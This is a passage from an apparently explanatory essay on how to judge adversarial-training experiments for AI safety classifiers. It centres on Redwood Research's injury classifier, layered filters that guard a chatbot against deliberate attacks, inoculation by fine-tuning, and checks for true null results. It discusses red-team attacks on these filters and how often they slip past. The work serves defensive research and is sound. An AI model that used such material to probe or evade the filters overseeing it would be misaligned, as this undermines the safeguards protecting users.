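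| Small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 8.8 | 0.036% | Filter design, base models, questions and payments |
| Probe on the chatbot's activations, followed by a filter | 5.1 | 0.050% | Filter design, protected chatbot |

The failure rate fell by almost three-quarters from the first system to the last, but retraining may not have caused any of the drop. For the second system, the company used the same kind of filter it had used for requests and let it read the answers too, without training it specially to do so. The failure rate halved. If that wasn't chance, the extra information probably caused it. The third system did use newly trained filters, but its failure rate was almost the same as the second's.

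The last system had one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts. An exact 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0.1 to 28 per million, which includes the first system's rate of 18.7. All four rates come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the filters miss fewer harmful requests in ordinary use.

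## How can a true null result be told from poor training choices?

A null result counts against adversarial training only if the training was carried out properly and the evaluation was large enough to detect an improvement. Redwood declined to call its injury classifier a negative result because poor training choices might explain the outcome. Any failed experiment could be explained this way, so the explanation needs evidence.

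There are four main explanations when adversarial training doesn't appear to lower the failure rate on ordinary inputs:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training doesn't help on this task | The classifier learns the attacks, but a large test shows no fewer ordinary failures, whatever the settings and model size |
| This model or dataset can't show the benefit | Better settings don't help, but a larger model or more varied attacks do |
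| The training was badly run | The same model and data do better with other settings |
| The test couldn't detect a benefit | The confidence interval includes both no change and a useful improvement, and a larger test narrows it |

More than one of these explanations can be true. They all predict that the failure rate will not fall, so telling them apart requires changing the training settings, the model, the data or the test.

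Some null results are also much stronger evidence than others. Let $e$ be the probability that the model, data and training were good enough for a real benefit to appear, and let $w$ be the test's chance of detecting that benefit. If adversarial training works, the experiment will still find nothing with probability $1-ew$. If it doesn't work, the experiment will find nothing almost every time. Finding nothing therefore favours "it doesn't work" by a factor of about

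$$\frac{1}{1-ew}$$

The factor is only 1.7 when $e=0.5$ and $w=0.8$, but about 10 when both are 0.95. On Redwood's ordinary stories, the baseline made so few mistakes that no improvement could have been statistically significant. That made $w$ zero and the factor 1, so the lack of a significant improvement there was no evidence either way, however good the training was.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

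Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to find out why a model fails on a challenge dataset, a collection of examples designed to be hard for it. They train the model on the original data and measure its accuracy on both the original and the challenge test sets. Then they fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, like a vaccine dose, and measure both accuracies again. They repeat this with larger doses, up to 1,000 examples. There are three clear outcomes:

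| Challenge test set | Original test set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises to about the original level | No change | The original training data lacked examples like these |
| No change | No change | The model can't adapt to these examples |
| Accuracy usually rises | Accuracy falls | The two datasets conflict, for example because their labels are distributed differently |

In one experiment, models had to decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. One challenge dataset added "and true is true" to the end of each statement, which misled the models without changing the right answer. A neural network called ESIM hadn't been trained on sentences like these, but it learned to handle them easily. Training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of its original training set, closed over 90% of the accuracy gap between the original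 test set and the challenge set. ESIM's accuracy on the original test set stayed high.

Misspelled words gave the second outcome. Fine-tuning barely reduced the gap, even for a version of ESIM that also read words letter by letter.

A dataset about numbers gave the third result. After training on 100 examples, ESIM closed the whole gap, but its accuracy on the original test set fell substantially. It is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few examples. The researchers found that three simple rules could label 82% of the dataset correctly. One rule was to answer "neither" whenever the statement contained "more than" or "less than", which was right 95% of the time. A model can therefore close the gap by learning a shortcut.

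A second challenge set can expose such a shortcut. In one question-answering dataset, each misleading sentence comes at the end of the passage, so a model can do well by ignoring the last sentence. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, shuffled the sentences to test for this. They also tested their models on trivia questions from another source. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019) generates challenge examples from templates, so the researchers can control exactly how the training and test examples differ.

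The second outcome is the hardest to interpret, because bad settings can also leave both accuracies unchanged. In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021) tried inoculation on RoBERTa, a language model judging statements about tables. They tested three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. Training didn't converge at the two higher rates, so if they had tested only those, they might have blamed the model rather than the learning rate.

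After training on 100 examples at the lowest rate, the model's accuracy on statements edited to reverse the correct answer rose from 51% to 58%, but its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 75% to 67%. Using 300 examples made almost no further difference. Accuracy rose much more, from 54% to 79%, on edited statements about tables from the original training set. Testing only on those tables would have made the inoculation look far more successful than it was.

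Liu, Schwartz and Smith guarded against bad settings by trying learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and reporting results for the one that worked best on the challenge set. Choosing the rate this way makes improvement easier to find, so the failure to improve on misspelled words is more convincing.

Redwood could have fine-tuned its baseline classifier on 100 tool-assisted rewrites, then 500, then all 4,904, and tracked its misses on new rewrites and ordinary stories. Each training set would have needed similar numbers of injurious and harmless rewrites. Otherwise, as Liu, Schwartz and Smith warn, the classifier could do well on the new rewrites by always giving the more common label.

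Even the best outcome would have shown only that the classifier could learn the rewrites without getting worse on ordinary stories. Redwood's main question was whether it would get better on those stories. Inoculation is therefore most useful as an early check that the model can learn from the attacks at all.

### Seven checks, in order

The early checks are cheap, and the later ones are hard to interpret if the early ones fail.

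1. Measure the error on the attacks used in training. If it is high, the classifier hasn't learned them, and the experiment can't count against adversarial training. If it is low, the model was large enough to fit these examples.
2. Measure the error on new attacks of the same kind. If it is high although the training error is low, the classifier generalises poorly, perhaps because it had too few examples or they were too alike.
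3. Use the same training process on an easy attack that similar models have learned to resist. This is a positive control. If the classifier fails here too, the difficulty of the original attacks can't be the whole explanation, and the developers should look for a bug or a bad setting.
4. Vary the size of the model, the number of attacks and their share of the training data, one at a time. If none of these changes helps, a simple shortage of any one of them is unlikely, at least within the range tested.
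5. Tune the control, the classifier trained without attacks, as thoroughly as the adversarially trained one, and train several copies of each from different random starting points. Without this, nobody can attribute a difference between the two, or the lack of one, to the attacks.
6. Have new people attack the classifier with a method that played no part in its training. If it resists only the familiar attacks, it hasn't become robust in general.
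7. Test it on enough ordinary inputs to detect the smallest improvement that would matter. If the confidence interval still includes an improvement of that size, the developers can't claim that there was no effect.

If a classifier passes the first six checks but shows no useful improvement in a large enough test, that is a true null result for adversarial training on that task. If a classifier learns the familiar attacks but fails the sixth check, the test can still give a null result, though only for training on those attacks, since more varied ones might have worked.

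For the injury classifier, adding a meaningless string to the end of a snippet would be a suitable positive control. In the scaling study by Howe and colleagues, even a classifier with 7.6 million parameters learned to resist such strings. Redwood could have searched for strings that fooled the baseline, added them to as many snippets as it had rewrites, and trained with the same settings. Some of these snippets would have to be harmless, or the classifier could learn that a string means an injury. If the classifier learned to ignore the strings but didn't learn to handle the rewrites, the training process worked, and the rewrites were too hard for this model or needed more examples or different settings.

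### How much tuning can change the result

The best evidence on tuning comes from image classifiers. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) retrained networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, changing one setting at a time. The settings included the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the batch size (the number of images processed before each change). The table gives some of their results.

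| Network and settings | Correct, unaltered images | Correct, attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, reference settings | 82.5% | 53.6% |
| Smaller network, Adam optimiser | 83.2% | 48.9% |
| Smaller network, AdamW optimiser | 81.7% | 46.6% |
| Larger network, reference settings (batch size 128) | 86.1% | 56.6% |
| Larger network, batch size 512 | 86.3% | 50.2% |
| Larger network, batch size 512 and a higher learning rate | 86.5% | 55.5% |

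Accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, while accuracy under attack fell by up to seven points. A team choosing settings by accuracy on unaltered images would have preferred Adam to the reference optimiser and lost almost five points of robustness without noticing. This matters for the injury classifier because Redwood chose its final models using a validation set of mostly ordinary snippets.

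Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, had a similar effect. Earlier papers on adversarial training had used values between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different value could lower accuracy under attack by more than seven points. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found the same sensitivity in another network. Its accuracy under attack was 48.3% with a weight decay of 0.0003, 54.1% with 0.0005 and 49.7% with 0.0007.

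Some settings matter less. In experiments by Pang and colleagues, gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training made almost no difference, and neither did gradually strengthening the attack. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had found that gradually strengthening the attack improved accuracy by about 1.5 points on the same photographs and the same type of network. Without this, their network reached only 45.0% under attack, compared with 53.6% for the reference network above. They tested the final network, whereas Pang and colleagues kept the best version from any point in training. The gradual increase may therefore have offset overfitting that stopping early would have prevented.

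Poor tuning of the control can also make a useless method look good. Pang and colleagues cite benchmarks in which plain adversarial training, stopped early, did as well as almost all of the more complicated methods proposed to improve it. Supporters of a method should therefore apply the same checks to successes as to failures.

Tuning two models equally means giving each the same number of tuning attempts, even if their settings end up different. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues found that training against large changes to the images worked well over a narrower range of learning rates than training that started with small changes. Reusing the control's learning rate may therefore put the adversarially trained model at a disadvantage. Developers also need to train each model several times. In the same study, one digit classifier's error under attack had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across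 repeated runs, so a one-point difference between two single runs would be weak evidence that adversarial training had an effect.

These figures may not apply to the injury classifier, which started from a trained language model and learned from a fixed set of written attacks. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) provides closer evidence, since it used the same type of DeBERTa model and Redwood's ordinary training snippets. It compared two forms of adversarial training that used automatic perturbations instead of written attacks. One perturbed the embeddings, much like the mild adversarial training that all of Redwood's classifiers received. The other perturbed the activations in one hidden layer. The researchers then tested the classifiers on the human-written attacks in Redwood's test sets.

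Perturbing the hidden layer gave a better combination of ordinary performance and resistance to attack over much of the range tested. So the training method can change how well a model of this type resists Redwood's attacks, even without a larger model or more attack data. But the researchers measured how well the classifiers ranked injurious snippets above harmless ones, not how many they missed at a conservative threshold. They had also planted mislabelled examples in the training data to study another problem. For both reasons, their result doesn't show that Redwood could have lowered its random failure rate.

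### Checking the injury classifier

Redwood trained each classifier many times, but over a narrow range of learning rates. According to the appendix of *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, each classifier, including the baseline, had 25 runs of 12 hours, one for each combination of five random seeds and five learning rates. The highest learning rate was only four times the lowest. The classifier trained with paraphrases did best at the highest rate, and the other three did best at the second highest.

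When the best setting is the highest one tested, a higher one might be better. Gupta and colleagues succeeded with a learning rate 2.5 times the highest Redwood tested, although the best rate depends on the model, the task and the batch size.

The table applies the seven checks to the project, with the fourth split into its three parts.

| Check | What Redwood did or found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
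| Error on training attacks | Published no figure for the rewrites | Not reported |
| Error on new attacks of the same kind | Over 99% of held-out rewrites rated harmless at a threshold of 0.5, but very few injurious ones missed at the conservative threshold | Failed at 0.5, passed at the conservative threshold |
| Easy attack as a positive control | Described no such test | Not reported |
| Model size | Used one size, 304 million parameters | Not reported |
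| Number of attacks | Changed the number and the type of attack together | Not reported separately |
| Share of attacks in the training data | Repeated human-written attacks 3 to 5 times more often, with almost no effect | Done informally |
| Equal tuning and several seeds | Trained 25 models per classifier, including the baseline, but published results only for the best of each | Mostly done |
| Independent attack | Had contractors attack without the tool, but similar attacks were in the training data | Partly done |
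| Large enough test on ordinary inputs | Found only two misses by the baseline | Failed |

Redwood Research was right to deny that it had shown a negative result. The failed last check is enough to justify that denial, and it is a stronger reason than the training choices.

The comparison at looser thresholds, up to 0.1, is better evidence of a real null result, but nobody knows how many held-out rewrites the final classifier caught at those thresholds. If it had learned little that applied there, there would be no reason to expect it to do better on ordinary stories at the same thresholds.

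Nobody has gotten a clearly better result from the same model and attacks by changing the training settings, so there is no demonstration that poor training choices were to blame. Redwood's informal tests are slight evidence against that explanation, since neither repeated attacks nor different loss functions made much difference.

The experiment does support a narrower negative conclusion, that adding these 18,910 snippets to the training data for a single pass did not greatly improve this model on ordinary stories at any threshold tested. A developer considering the same recipe should take that result seriously, but it doesn't show that the recipe would fail with a model that had learned the rewrites properly.

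Redwood published its attack data with the paper and also released a classifier, so an outside researcher could still run the first check with little effort.

### Can bad execution excuse any failure?

If a supporter of adversarial training can respond to every failure by proposing a larger model, harder attacks or more frequent retraining, no experiment can count against the method, even if each proposal is reasonable. Redwood's retrospective is open to this objection because it lists improvements that might have led to success without specifying what result would have counted against the method.

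The way to answer the objection is to decide three things before training starts: which checks the classifier has to pass, how much tuning it will get, and how small an improvement would still matter. For a new version of the injury project, the plan might be:

- The classifier must catch 95% of the injurious rewrites it trained on and 85% of new ones, while accepting most harmless rewrites.
- Each version gets 50 training runs, with learning rates that differ by up to a factor of 100 and between one and five passes through the data. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, the team extends the range once.
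- The smallest improvement of interest is a halving of the misses on ordinary stories, at a threshold where the baseline misses about 2%.

Suppose the classifier passes the first requirement and the other checks, and it and the baseline each miss 49 of 2,447 ordinary injurious snippets. If these are treated as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their miss rates runs from about 0.68 to 1.48. Halving the miss rate would give a ratio of 0.5, which is outside the interval, so the team could report a true null result for improvements that large and could not later attribute the result to poor training choices. There could still be a smaller improvement, and the result could differ at a stricter threshold.

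If the classifier still can't learn the rewrites after 50 runs, the team should report that this model failed to learn these attacks within the budget. That finding is useful to anyone with a similar budget, but it isn't a null result for adversarial training in general. A supporter who thinks a larger model would succeed can write a new plan to test that claim.

The first requirement must not depend on the main result. If the team counted training as successful only when ordinary failures fell, every null result would count as failed training, and the objection would be correct. The rewrites avoid this problem because a classifier can learn to recognise them without improving on ordinary stories.

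Null results add up as evidence against a method, even when each can be partly blamed on poor training choices. Suppose each experiment has a 50% chance of being well run and, if it is, an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. A method that works would then produce a null result in 60% of experiments, but five null results in five independent experiments only about 8% of the time. Five null results are therefore about 13 times as likely if the method doesn't work as if it does. This ratio is smaller if the teams all make the same mistakes, for example by copying one another's settings. If none of the five experiments could have detected an improvement, the ratio is 1 and the null results are not evidence either way.
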